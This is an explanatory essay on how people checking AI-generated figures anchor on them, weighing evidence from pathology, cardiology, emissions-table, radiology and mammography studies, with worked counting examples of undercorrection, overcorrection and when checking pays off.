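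An assistant's figure sometimes hardly changes people's estimates. *Can AI Mitigate Human Perceptual Biases?* (Geuy, Rising and colleagues, 2023) reports a pilot study in which six participants briefly saw line charts and marked each chart's average height from memory. People tend to place the mark too low. For 35 of the 50 charts, participants also saw a red line at the height that an AI model had predicted, with a small random error added. Their average error was −6.14 without the line and −5.96 with it. If the line was right on average, that change corresponds to a weight of only about 0.03 on the line.

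Nobody had told the six participants that the red line came from an AI. One said they tried to match it closely, and another ignored it because it seemed unhelpful. The study is a weak counterexample because it was so small and didn't label the advice, but it suggests that people give a number little weight unless it has some apparent authority, or at least an explanation.

### Tumour percentages with and without an AI figure

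Pathologists often estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because a genetic test can give a misleading result if the sample contains too few. Counting every cell would be more accurate but takes too long for routine work, so they usually estimate by eye. Rosbach and colleagues chose the task partly because experts are known to disagree about it.

The 28 participants all worked in pathology, and more than half had over 15 years of experience. Each estimated the tumour percentage in 20 images without AI help. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again, this time seeing an AI system's percentage, the cells it had detected and some example images. In both rounds, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. The AI system was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

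The average error was smaller with the AI figure, whether or not there was a countdown:

| Condition | Average error alone | Average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| No countdown | 13.6 percentage points | 11.7 percentage points |
| 10-second countdown | 15.3 percentage points | 12.2 percentage points |

Some individual judgements got worse with AI. Rosbach and colleagues checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the participant's unaided estimate had been on the correct side, but the new one was on the wrong side, as was the AI's. In 29 others, the participant moved from the wrong side to the correct side, where the AI's figure was. The researchers call the 38 cases automation bias and put its rate at about 7%.

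Average error can improve while threshold judgements get worse, or the reverse, because a threshold judgement depends only on which side of the threshold the estimate falls. If the true percentage is 60, changing an estimate from 80 to 70 halves the error but doesn't affect a decision based on a 25% threshold. If the true percentage is 27, changing an estimate from 26 to 24 adds only two points of error but puts the sample on the wrong side. An overestimate that crosses the threshold can be dangerous, because the laboratory may test too little tumour DNA and wrongly report that a mutation is absent.

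The 38 harmful and 29 helpful changes don't prove that the AI did more harm than good at the threshold. If both kinds of change were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would often happen by chance among 67 cases. The counts also include only changes to the AI's side of the threshold, not changes away from it. The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including the many where the AI's figure was on the correct side and couldn't have misled anyone about the threshold. The rate must therefore be higher among cases where the AI's figure was on the wrong side.

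Participants also appeared to rely on the AI more when a countdown limited their time. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. Each condition had 19 overturned judgements, but the average error in those cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without.

### Anchoring or ordinary variation?

*Anchoring* is the influence of a figure someone has already seen on their later judgement. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that even an irrelevant figure can have this effect. The tumour figure was relevant, so a participant who moved towards it may have been using good information sensibly. Movement is a bias only if it goes beyond what the information justifies, so a positive weight alone isn't enough to establish bias.

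A more basic difficulty is that people don't give the same estimate twice. Suppose a pathologist estimates 34%, and two weeks later estimates 42% while ignoring the AI's figure of 46%. The second estimate is 8 points closer to the AI's figure, out of an original gap of 12, so the weight of advice is 8/12, or 0.67, even though the AI had no influence.

Rosbach and colleagues had no group that repeated the task without AI, so their study can't separate this kind of variation from real influence. Their measure of reliance makes the problem worse:

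reliance = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

Every change raises the numerator, including a change away from the advice. If the first estimate, the AI figure and the second estimate were independent and equally precise readings of the same image, the second estimate would be as likely to fall closer to the AI figure as to the first estimate. The formula treats these two cases symmetrically, so reliance would average exactly 0.5 even if the AI figure had no influence. The study's overall average was 0.51.

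The AI may still have influenced the pathologists despite that match. A pathologist who tends to estimate high will probably do so both times, which keeps the two estimates close together and should bring the score below 0.5 if they ignore the AI. The AI's precision also varied between images. Without a comparison group, it's impossible to tell how much of the 0.51 is due to the AI's influence.

The researchers' main statistical test has the same weakness. They used a regression to predict the assisted estimate from the participant's first estimate and the AI figure, and found coefficients of 0.55 and 0.44. They read the second coefficient as evidence of anchoring. But two noisy readings of the same truth are correlated anyway, because both are higher when there is more tumour. If the true percentage varies between images with standard deviation *τ*, and all three readings have independent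 errors with standard deviation *σ*, then with no influence at all each coefficient should be:

coefficient = *τ*² / (2*τ*² + *σ*²)

With a spread of 25 points between images and an error of 10 points per reading, both coefficients are 0.46. In the regression, the AI figure helps predict the person's second estimate because both are near the truth.

Even the effect of the countdown could arise this way. The unaided estimates were less accurate under time pressure, and a noisier first estimate predicts the second one less well, so the regression will put less weight on it and more on the AI figure. This matches the results, where the AI coefficient rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the coefficient for the first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The comparison therefore isn't enough to establish that people rely on an AI more when they are rushed, though they may well do so.

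Rosbach and colleagues also divided the estimates by whether the AI or the participant was closer to the truth. The AI coefficient was 0.74 where the AI was closer and 0.30 where the participant was, which they interpret as people partly discounting bad advice. But the split would produce a difference in the same direction even if participants had ignored the AI, because a second, independent reading would also tend to land nearer to whichever figure was closer to the truth.

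The drop in average error is harder to explain by random variation, because repeating an estimate changes it but doesn't make it more accurate on average. Either the AI figure moved the participants' estimates closer to the truth, or the participants had improved with practice, since everyone did the AI round second. The AI figure probably had some influence, because it was on the screen and the experiments with crowds found that people respond to such figures. The study can't show how large that influence was or how much of it was unjustified.

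A better test would show different figures to different people at random. Suppose half of a group of reviewers see an assistant's count of 430 birds for a photograph and the other half see 330. If their final counts average 410 and 360, then:

pull of the figure = (410 − 360) / (430 − 330) = 0.5

Ordinary variation affects both halves equally, so it doesn't inflate the result, and neither does the fact that the reviewer and the assistant are looking at the same birds. The test doesn't require the reviewer to make an estimate first, so it can measure the influence of the assistant's figure in the usual arrangement, where the reviewer sees it from the start.

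### Heart scans that a machine or a person measured first

A larger trial at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, published in 2023, used a different kind of randomisation. It examined measurements of the heart's *ejection fraction*, the percentage of blood that its main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. In hospitals, a sonographer, who performs ultrasound scans, often measures it first by tracing the chamber's outline. A cardiologist then adjusts the tracing and approves the result.

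The researchers took 3,495 existing heart scans and randomly assigned each one to an AI system or a sonographer for the first measurement. One of ten cardiologists then reviewed the scan with the tracing from that measurement on the screen, without being told whether the AI or a sonographer had made it. When asked to guess which it was, the cardiologists were right for 32% of the scans, wrong for 24% and unsure about the rest. The researchers also had a cardiologist's earlier reading of every scan, from the patient's 2019 clinical report.

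| Average difference from the cardiologist's final reading | AI measured first | Sonographer measured first |
|---|---|---|
| First measurement, on the screen | 2.79 points | 3.77 points |
| Earlier independent reading | 6.29 points | 7.23 points |

The final readings were more than twice as far from the independent reading as from the AI figure on the screen. When a sonographer measured first, they were nearly twice as far from the independent reading as from the sonographer's figure. The researchers attribute this gap to anchoring. The effect can't be peculiar to AI, because the pattern was much the same in both cases.

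Ordinary variation is a weaker objection here than in the tumour study. If the errors follow a bell curve, average differences of 2.79 and 6.29 points correspond to standard deviations of about 3.5 and 7.9. If the AI figure had no influence on the cardiologists, the random error in their final readings could be no more than about 3.5 points, and the error in the 2019 readings would have to be at least 7.1. The same kind of specialist would then have been twice as precise in the trial as in the clinic. It is more likely that the AI figure had some influence on the final readings.

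But part of that influence may come from measuring the same heartbeat rather than from psychology. The ejection fraction varies a little from beat to beat, and the tracing on the screen covered only one. A cardiologist who adjusted it was working from the same beat and the same images as the first measurement, while the 2019 reading could have used others. To isolate the psychological effect, the researchers would have needed cardiologists to trace the same heartbeat without seeing the first tracing.

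The results also show that the first figure's influence on the reviewer can be useful. Final readings that began with the AI's figure were on average 0.94 points closer to the independent 2019 readings than those that began with a sonographer's. The cardiologists changed the AI's figure by more than 5 points in 16.8% of scans, compared with 27.2% for the sonographers' figures. Sonographers took a median of about two minutes to make a measurement that the AI could make for them. If the first figure influences the final one, a more consistent first figure should make the final readings more consistent too.

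A later trial extended the approach from one measurement to the whole report on a heart scan. Kaiser Permanente, a large American healthcare provider, ran it in northern California to find out whether AI drafts could save time without making the reports less accurate (Kaiser Permanente, *The KP AI ECHO INSIGHT Study*). According to the registry entry reproduced in Syfrah (2025), the trial planned to assign each of 1,200 scans or patients to an AI system, a sonographer or a cardiologist for the first draft. A different cardiologist would then finalise the report without knowing where the draft came from.

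The researchers presented the results in November 2026, before peer review. Buzby (2026) reports in *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time* that the cardiologists couldn't tell AI drafts from human ones. They substantially revised 50.6% of the AI drafts and 49.7% of the human drafts, according to O'Sullivan (2026) in *AI may help cardiologists review echocardiogram reports faster*. These rates are much higher than at Cedars-Sinai, probably because a change to any one of several findings, such as the severity of a leaking valve, counted as a substantial revision.

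The cardiologists substantially changed half of the drafts, which suggests that they weren't simply approving them. But the trial's main measure of accuracy, according to Syfrah, was the share of drafts that the final cardiologist did not substantially change. This measures agreement by someone who has already seen the draft. The researchers also planned to compare the final reports with earlier clinical reports and with a consensus of cardiologists. O'Sullivan says that reports with AI assistance were more consistent with the earlier ones. This is better evidence for the AI than the revision rate, because the earlier cardiologists had not seen its drafts.

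Both heart trials hid whether a figure came from an AI or a sonographer, which was the right choice for comparing the two. They therefore didn't test what happens when reviewers know that a figure comes from an AI. In everyday use the source is usually obvious, and the experiments with crowds suggest that labelling a figure as an AI's can move people's estimates further towards it.

### Why later agreement is weak evidence

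When a reviewer sees the assistant's figure and then gives a final figure close to it, the agreement seems to confirm that the assistant was right. Rearranging the formula for the weight of advice shows why it may not:

final − advice = (1 − *w*) × (first − advice)

The final difference between the reviewer's figure and the assistant's is the original difference multiplied by 1 − *w*. A reviewer with a weight of 0.8 removes 80% of any disagreement, whichever figure was wrong. Starting from 380 birds, that reviewer would answer 420 if the assistant said 430, and 340 if it said 330. Both answers are 10 birds from the assistant's figure, although the assistant missed 40 birds in the first case and 140 in the second.

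A high correlation between the assistant's figures and the reviewer's final figures can be misleading. If an assistant produces random numbers with the same spread as the reviewer's own counts, and the reviewer moves halfway towards each one, the final figures will have a correlation of about 0.71 with the assistant's numbers. Someone who saw only that correlation might conclude that the assistant was fairly good at counting.

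Adding more reviewers doesn't solve the problem if they all see the same figure. Suppose three people would have counted 400, 440 and 480 birds on their own. The table shows their final estimates if each of them moves halfway towards the assistant's figure.

| Assistant's figure | Final counts | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400, 440, 480 | 80 | 440 |
| 430 | 415, 435, 455 | 40 | 435 |
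| 330 | 365, 385, 405 | 40 | 385 |

The reviewers' estimates are twice as close to each other after they see the assistant's figure, whether that figure is 430 or 330. The colony has 470 birds, so their average has moved further from the truth in both cases. Buzby reports that AI assistance made the heart reports more consistent, which can help a doctor compare this year's scan with last year's, but a biased assistant would also produce consistent reports.

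Agreement may also make reviewers more confident than the evidence warrants. In the tumour study, participants' average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale when they had the AI figure. Some of that increase was justified, because their estimates had become more accurate. But participants who were more confident in an assisted estimate also scored higher on reliance, so their confidence was not evidence that they had checked the AI figure independently.

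The same arithmetic affects organisations that judge an assistant by how much reviewers correct it. Suppose the assistant counts 40 birds too low on average, and reviewers have unbiased counts of their own but give the assistant's figure a weight of 0.5. Their corrections will average only 20 birds, so anyone who treats the corrections as the assistant's error will underestimate it by half. If the organisation then tests the next version of the assistant against the reviewed figures, a version with the same bias will appear to be only 20 birds too low. Comparing the assistant's figures with counts that people made before seeing them would show the full error of 40.

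## Which errors reviewers catch and why checking weakens

The most direct way to test how well people check figures is to give them some wrong ones and see how many they reject. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) did this with 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables from companies' greenhouse gas emissions reports. Every table came with a claim such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the worker had to mark the value as correct or incorrect.

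The researchers wrote these values by hand instead of using an AI to extract them, so they could choose which were wrong and how. They modelled the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made with similar tables. Experts had already settled the right answers.

The researchers took their hypotheses from survey research. When someone has sorted survey answers into categories, a second person often checks the sorting with the first person's codes in view. This is *dependent verification*, which means checking a figure while looking at it, and it is also the usual way of checking an AI assistant. A reviewer who works like this can make two kinds of mistake, and each has its own rate:

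undercorrection = wrong figures accepted / all wrong figures

overcorrection = right figures marked as wrong / all right figures

Neither the undercorrection rate nor the overcorrection rate means much without the other. A reviewer who accepts everything has an undercorrection rate of 100% and an overcorrection rate of 0%, and these numbers are reversed for a reviewer who rejects everything.

Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and four of them had wrong values. Workers judged about two-thirds of the seven correctly. Every worker saw a supposed AI value, so the experiment can't separate errors they missed because they trusted the AI from errors they missed because the tables were hard to read.

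### Wrong digits, wrong cells and wrong definitions

The workers' success depended heavily on the type of error.

| Type of error | Share of workers who caught it |
|---|---|
| Altered digits | 82% |
| Value from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions | about 77% |
| Value that breaks the rules for what counts | 31% |

A reviewer can catch an altered digit by searching the table for the number and not finding it. This check misses a value from the wrong cell, because that value is in the table. To catch the third type of error, the reviewer has to understand what the number measures. Under the rules, for example, a value had to cover the whole company and be an absolute amount in tonnes. A figure for one country's offices could therefore be wrong even if it appeared under the right year and heading. The rules were at the bottom of every screen, so forgetting them doesn't explain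 the low score.

The same lack of understanding led workers to reject a correct value. Companies can calculate the emissions from their electricity using either the local grid average or the contracts they have signed. Workers needed to know the difference to check a table from BlackBerry, and only 21% accepted its correct value. This was probably one of the three correct values among the last seven tables, because the first three tables came in both correct and incorrect versions. If so, rejections of that value alone would make the overcorrection rate at least 26%.

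Counts can go wrong in the same three ways. Someone might type 340 instead of 430, copy last year's count, or count the same antelope in two overlapping photographs. If reviewers of counts resemble these workers, they will miss the double-counted antelope most often.

Workers spent about as long on tables with wrong values as on tables with correct ones, averaging 54 and 55 seconds. Time spent on the whole task had almost no simple correlation with accuracy. When Beck and colleagues sorted the workers into four groups by time and adjusted for other differences, the slower groups caught more errors but also rejected more correct values.

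### The effect of having to type the right value

Half of the workers only had to mark a value as incorrect, while the other half also had to type the correct value. Workers who had to type corrections flagged fewer values, so they accepted more wrong ones but also rejected fewer right ones. This is consistent with workers sometimes deciding that a slight doubt wasn't worth the trouble of typing a correction.

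The effect of typing on overall accuracy is less clear. In a simple comparison in the preprint, accuracy was 68% with typing and 66% without, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.028). The preprint's regressions, which adjusted for the workers' age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes and time spent, showed no change. In the abstract of the journal version, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) report fewer corrections and more accepted errors but make no claim about accuracy.

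Accuracy is a poor guide here anyway, because it mixes the two kinds of mistake in proportions that depend on the test:

accuracy = 1 − (share of wrong figures × undercorrection + share of right figures × overcorrection)

Suppose typing raises undercorrection by 3 percentage points and lowers overcorrection by 9. Accuracy would rise by about 2 points in the experiment, where four of seven values were wrong, and by more than 8 points in the batch of 1,000 photographs, where 5% of the figures are seriously wrong. In both cases, more wrong figures would get through even though accuracy improved.

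### Attitudes, bonuses and first impressions

About 1,200 of the workers had answered six questions about AI and automation a week earlier, in what looked like an unrelated survey. Those with more negative views accepted fewer wrong values and rejected more right ones, and were more accurate overall. Attitudes predicted performance better than demographic differences did. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something that goes along with scepticism, such as general caution, may be the real cause.

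More than half of the values that counted in this test were wrong, which favours anyone inclined to reject, so I would not conclude that sceptics are better at reviewing a good assistant. The table compares two invented reviewers, first in a similar test and then in the batch of 1,000 photographs.

| | Sceptical reviewer | Trusting reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Undercorrection | 20% | 40% |
| Overcorrection | 30% | 20% |
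| Accuracy with four wrong values and three right | 76% | 69% |
| Accuracy with 50 wrong values and 950 right | 71% | 79% |
| Wrong figures accepted in the batch | 10 | 20 |
| Right figures rejected in the batch | 285 | 190 |

The sceptic does better than the trusting reviewer on the test but worse on the batch, despite reviewing the same way in both. Which reviewer an organisation should prefer depends on how much time missed errors and false alarms waste. The sceptic catches ten more errors but raises 95 more false alarms. If a missed error wastes 60 minutes and a false alarm wastes 5, the sceptic saves 600 minutes and wastes 475. If a false alarm wastes 10 minutes, the sceptic wastes 950, and the trusting reviewer is the better choice.

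Some workers could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference. It may have been too small, since an average worker could expect only about 7 pence from it. Or the workers may already have been doing their best, in which case a bonus couldn't help them tell one kind of electricity figure from another.

The researchers also varied the first three tables, which were all correct for half of the workers and all wrong for the rest. This had no clear effect on how workers judged the next seven tables. Beck and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people relied more on a system and made more errors if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. Three tables may be too few to form a lasting impression. Every worker also saw at least four wrong values in ten tables, so this experiment doesn't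 show how people behave after hundreds of correct figures.

### When a check is worth the time

A reviewer who skips a check isn't necessarily being careless. Suppose that checking a figure takes 2 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and that an error costs 60 minutes if it gets through. Leaving aside the time needed to correct an error once somebody has found it, a check pays when:

error rate × chance of detection × cost of an error > cost of checking

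If 5% of the figures are wrong, a check takes 2 minutes and saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes, so it is worth doing. A reviewer who believes only 1% are wrong expects to save 0.48 minutes and will skip it. The break-even error rate is 2 / (0.8 × 60), or about 4.2%.

For the batch of 1,000 photographs, accepting everything would let through 50 errors and lose 3,000 minutes. Checking everything would take 2,000 minutes and let through ten errors, with another 600 minutes lost, for a total of 2,600. Checking is worthwhile, but it saves only 400 minutes, so a small mistake in any of the inputs could reverse the decision.

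The chance of detection is one of those inputs. Reviewers in the emissions experiment caught 31% of errors against the definition rules, and at that rate the same check would save only 0.93 minutes. A quick check is therefore hardest to justify for the errors that reviewers miss most often. Those errors need a better check or a reviewer who knows the subject.

Reviewers also have less reason to check because they spend the 2 minutes, while an error usually takes time from whoever uses the figure later. If the reviewer would lose only 10 of the 60 minutes, checking saves them an expected 0.4 minutes. Having to type a correction weakens the incentive further, because the reviewer spends a minute typing and may get back none of the 60 minutes it saves the organisation.

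Reviewers who estimate the error rate from the errors they catch can underestimate it, and the less carefully they check, the more accurate the assistant seems. In this example, a reviewer who checks everything catches 40 errors in 1,000 figures. If they take the error rate to be 4%, the expected saving falls to 1.92 minutes, and they will conclude that checking isn't worth it. If they then check more quickly and catch only half of the errors, the rate will seem to be 2.5%, although the assistant hasn't improved.

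### Longer checks and better assistants

A real reviewer can also choose how long to look. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a check as a search for an error that may or may not be there. If finding an error that is there takes *κ* minutes on average, the chance of having found it after *V* minutes is:

chance of detection = 1 − *e*^(−*V*/*κ*)

Each extra minute is less useful than the one before it. The best time to stop depends on the error rate *q* and on a threshold *q*₀, below which checking doesn't pay at all:

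*q*₀ = *κ* / (cost of a missed error − cost of repairing a found one)

best checking time = *κ* × ln(*q* / *q*₀)

In Lijo's example, a search takes 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and a missed error wastes 600 minutes, which puts the threshold at about 0.85%. The table applies the formulas to assistants of different quality.

| Share of drafts with an error | Best checking time | Share of drafts that still have an error afterwards |
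|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% |

In this model, a more accurate assistant saves the reviewer time but does not reduce the errors that get through, until it is good enough to use unchecked. The exact result depends on the shape of the detection curve, and Lijo shows that it does not hold for some other curves. Still, the model gives a reason why a better assistant may not improve the final figures, even when reviewers behave sensibly.

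The model can also be used to estimate the loss when a reviewer misjudges the error rate. Suppose that 10% of drafts have an error and the reviewer thinks it is 2%. They will spend about 8 minutes less on each check and let through five times as many errors, which leaves everyone about 12 minutes worse off per draft. A reviewer who instead believes that half of the drafts have an error wastes only about 4 minutes. When nobody knows how good an assistant is, underestimating it is therefore less harmful than overestimating it.

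### Reviewers with false information about the error rate

Lijo then tested what happens when someone gives reviewers a false error rate. These reviewers were sessions of a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, not people. Each one checked a short financial brief with nine figures about three companies. It could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole brief. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so a full check took 27 minutes and was worth doing if more than 4.5% of briefs had an error.

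When the instructions gave the true error rate, the model mostly checked everything or nothing. It usually checked nothing at 2%, checked everything in about half of the reviews at 5%, and always checked everything at 10% or higher. A partial check still had some value, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

Lijo then gave the model 40 briefs, 12 of which (30%) had an error, but told it that the error rate was 3%. The model made about seven fewer lookups per brief than when it had the true rate, and it missed nine of the 12 errors instead of none. Based on the times given in the instructions, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of damage.

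The model's decision to skip the full check was reasonable at a rate of 3%, because not checking would lose an expected 18 minutes and a full check would take 27. A single lookup would have been slightly better than none, but most of the harm came from the false rate. The model corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, and all the errors that got through were in lines it hadn't looked at.

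In another version, the instructions also told the model to treat the claimed rate as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews it called the rate unverified and then checked nothing, and it missed seven of the 12 errors.

The experiment shows how badly a wrong error rate can mislead a reviewer that follows its instructions closely. People may behave differently. The students in Skitka's flight simulation underestimated their aid's reliability and still missed events it hadn't announced, so a mistaken belief about the error rate can't fully explain why people miss things.

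Lijo also re-analyses a study in which consultants did a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Those without GPT-4 were correct 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes on average. Those with GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it were correct 60.0% of the time and took 26.2 minutes. The model of over-trust predicts this combination of faster work and more errors. But the published results don't show how much the consultants checked, and people with little to lose from a wrong answer might check just as little without over-trusting GPT-4.

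### Rare errors and steady performance

The emissions workers caught 82% of altered digits in a test where errors were very common. Errors are probably harder to catch when they are rare, as they are in a good assistant's work. Lijo points to a 2005 paper in *Nature* by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, who found that people searching images often miss items that seldom appear.

Part of this could be reasonable behaviour. Suppose a reviewer notices something odd about a count, of a kind that is ten times as common in wrong counts as in right ones. Multiplying the odds by ten gives the chance that the count is wrong:

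| Wrong figures before looking | Odds of an error before | Odds after the odd sign | Chance that the count is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in 7 | 4 to 3 | 40 to 3 | 93% |
| 5 in 100 | 5 to 95 | 50 to 95 | 34% |

Almost anyone would reject the count in the first case. A reviewer who accepts the count in the second case will be right about two times in three, but one who always does so will accept every error that shows no clearer sign than this one. A 34% chance of a serious error is more than enough to justify a second look, so the remedy is to make a second look easy.

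*Complacency* is checking less because an automated system has been working well. Beck and colleagues cite evidence that people rely more on an algorithm after it has performed well, but a short run of good results is weak evidence of reliability. An assistant that gets 5% of figures wrong has a 36% chance of getting 20 in a row right, if its errors are independent. A reviewer who has just seen such a run may check less carefully, although the next figure still has a 5% chance of being wrong.

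Long use of an assistant may also weaken a reviewer's ability to work without it. Sánchez cites a study of doctors who had begun to use AI routinely in colonoscopy. They found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced, but in only 22.4% when they worked without it afterwards. This was a single before-and-after study, and something else could have caused the drop. If the doctors did lose skill, they would be less likely to catch a growth that the software misses.

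### How much experience helps

Experienced reviewers seem harder to mislead, but the evidence comes from judgements on ordered scales rather than counts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan once with AI marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, the AI had marked at least one harmless feature as an aneurysm.

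The radiologists rated each stretch of artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm). The table shows how often they gave a rating of 1 to places the AI had wrongly marked.

| Readers | Rated 1 without AI | Rated 1 with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees with up to a year in neuroradiology | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Qualified radiologists | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Qualified neuroradiologists | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

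The trainees also recommended a follow-up scan for 21 of these false findings, compared with 9 when they saw no AI marks. The change among the qualified radiologists could be due to chance, and the neuroradiologists' ratings were about the same with or without the marks.

But the trainees also gained the most from the AI. They found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it, while the two more experienced groups had little room to improve. A rule barring inexperienced readers from using the AI would therefore have prevented many false alarms, but those readers would have missed more real aneurysms.

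Each group had only three readers, so one unusual person could have changed the pattern. Kim and colleagues also showed all nine readers five correct AI findings beforehand to build their trust, and told them to look at the AI's marks first, so the results may overstate how easily trainees are misled under a different routine. The results also concern only false marks, so they can't show whether experience protects readers against missing what the AI misses. Many of the readers worried little about such misses because they assumed that the makers had tuned the software to find nearly everything.

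Two of the radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding that they personally doubted, because of the legal consequences if it turned out to be real. A reviewer in that position has a strong reason to defer too much to the AI, and better information about the AI's error rate wouldn't remove that reason.

Sánchez's review reports that mammogram readers' accuracy fell sharply when an AI gave incorrect suggestions. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites Dratsch and colleagues' 2023 mammography experiment among the evidence that wrong suggestions cause mistakes people could have avoided alone. Professional training reduces the risk of following a bad suggestion in some settings, but it may not remove it.

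### Warnings, detail and cheaper corrections

Reviewers who check too little because they underestimate how many errors there are might check more if told about the errors. Vicente and Matute tested this in three experiments with an invented disease. Participants judged whether each tissue sample had more dark cells or more light ones, which determined whether the patient was ill. They judged 60 samples with help from a consistently biased AI, then 25 more on their own.

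In the first experiment, one group read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, another that it was right 80% of the time, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. Although the two percentages are equivalent, the error wording did more than the accuracy wording to stop people from following the AI's wrong suggestions and from repeating its bias after the AI was removed. Two earlier studies had found no difference between the wordings, so the advantage may depend on the task.

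In the second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also made people less likely to adopt the AI's bias. In the third, people who had the AI made more errors than people who worked alone, even after a warning. For a judgement that people can already make well, working without a biased assistant was more effective than being warned about it.

People can keep an AI assistant's bias after they stop using it. If they have worked with the assistant for months, their unaided estimates may already lean the same way as its figures, so comparing the two may not reveal the bias.

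*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) also found that warnings about errors worked better than reminders of duty. Participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI's on-screen recommendations. Reading about possible system errors led them to examine the evidence more thoroughly, but reading that they were responsible for the decision did not. Together with the failed bonus in the emissions experiment, this suggests that the problem for many reviewers is less a lack of motivation than a lack of reason to suspect a particular figure.

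People who verified more also chose more suitable applicants. This doesn't prove that the warning improved anyone's choices, because people who are good at choosing applicants may also tend to check more carefully.

Kupfer and colleagues also recommend showing reviewers data that is less aggregated. A reviewer of the colony photograph, for example, could check a separate count for each quarter of the image instead of one total. The evidence for this remedy is weaker. Participants who saw highly summarised data spent less time on the summary screen, which suggests they processed the data less thoroughly but doesn't show that they made worse decisions.

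General training in how AI works is not enough on its own. Sánchez reports a trial in which doctors with such training still followed a model's wrong advice. A warning has to change what reviewers expect to find in the figures they are checking. For example, "This program counts too few birds in dense colonies" shows reviewers where to look, unlike a general reminder that AI can make mistakes.

The most direct remedy, based on the emissions experiment, is to make corrections easier. Workers who only had to flag a value accepted fewer errors than those who had to type a new one. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and a second group correct those the first has flagged. They didn't test this arrangement, which would probably also produce more false alarms for the second group to deal with.

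Making the check quicker should help too. If better marks on a photograph cut the check from 2 minutes to 1 and it still caught 80% of errors, the break-even error rate would fall from 4.2% to 2.1%. Checking would then be worthwhile even for a reviewer who believed the assistant was wrong only 3% of the time. Giving reviewers more time may also help, though the study of pathologists under a countdown couldn't establish how much time pressure increases their reliance on AI.

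### Imperfect checks that still improve the result

Reviewers can rely on an assistant too much and still do better with it than without it. The strongest example in Sánchez's review is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two people. Cancer is rare in screening, so one would expect people to miss some cases.

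| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The scan-reading workload also fell by 44%. The second row is the most important for judging over-reliance because it includes cancers that both the readers and the AI missed, which come to light later whether or not anyone agreed with the AI. If readers had stopped looking carefully and the AI had missed many cancers, the rate of these cancers should have risen. It was slightly lower with AI support, but the difference could be due to chance, and the data are also consistent with a rate up to 18% higher.

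Some readers may well have missed a cancer because the AI didn't mark it. The trial can't measure how often this happened, but AI-supported readings found more cancers overall despite any such misses.

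## What the assistant shows and says to the person checking it

What the assistant reports along with its figure largely determines how long a person takes to check it and which errors they can find. For the photograph of 470 birds in which the assistant found 430, it could give any of four reports.

| Report | What the reviewer can test | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 430 | Whether the number is absurd | Every individual error |
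| 430, probably between 410 and 450 | How often such ranges contain the true count, over many photographs | Which birds are missing from this one |
| 430, with a mark on every counted bird | Whether each mark is on a real bird, and whether any bird has two | The 40 birds without marks |
| 430 marks and a list of doubtful areas | Each mark, and the areas most likely to hold missed birds | Birds missed outside those areas |

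When an assistant gives a range instead of a single number, testing it requires careful recounts of many photographs, because a 90% range should contain the true count in about nine out of ten. A range taken from repeated counts of the same photograph reflects only random error. Suppose the assistant counts a photograph 20 times and gets between 425 and 435 every time. If all 20 counts miss the same birds in the shade, the range will exclude the true count of 470, however many times the assistant repeats the count.

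Marks don't reveal the birds the assistant left out. In this example, a reviewer could correctly approve all 430 marks and the count would still be 40 too low.

A list of doubtful areas shortens the search for those 40. Suppose the assistant lists two shaded patches that hold 30 of them. When counting alone, the reviewer found 380 of the 470 birds, about 81%. At that rate, the reviewer would find 24 of the 30 and raise the count to 454. The reviewer will probably still miss the other ten, because nothing draws attention to them. The list might make the reviewer less likely to find them, as happened to the breast-screening readers who overlooked cancers the AI hadn't marked.

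### A copied figure with its page, row and definition

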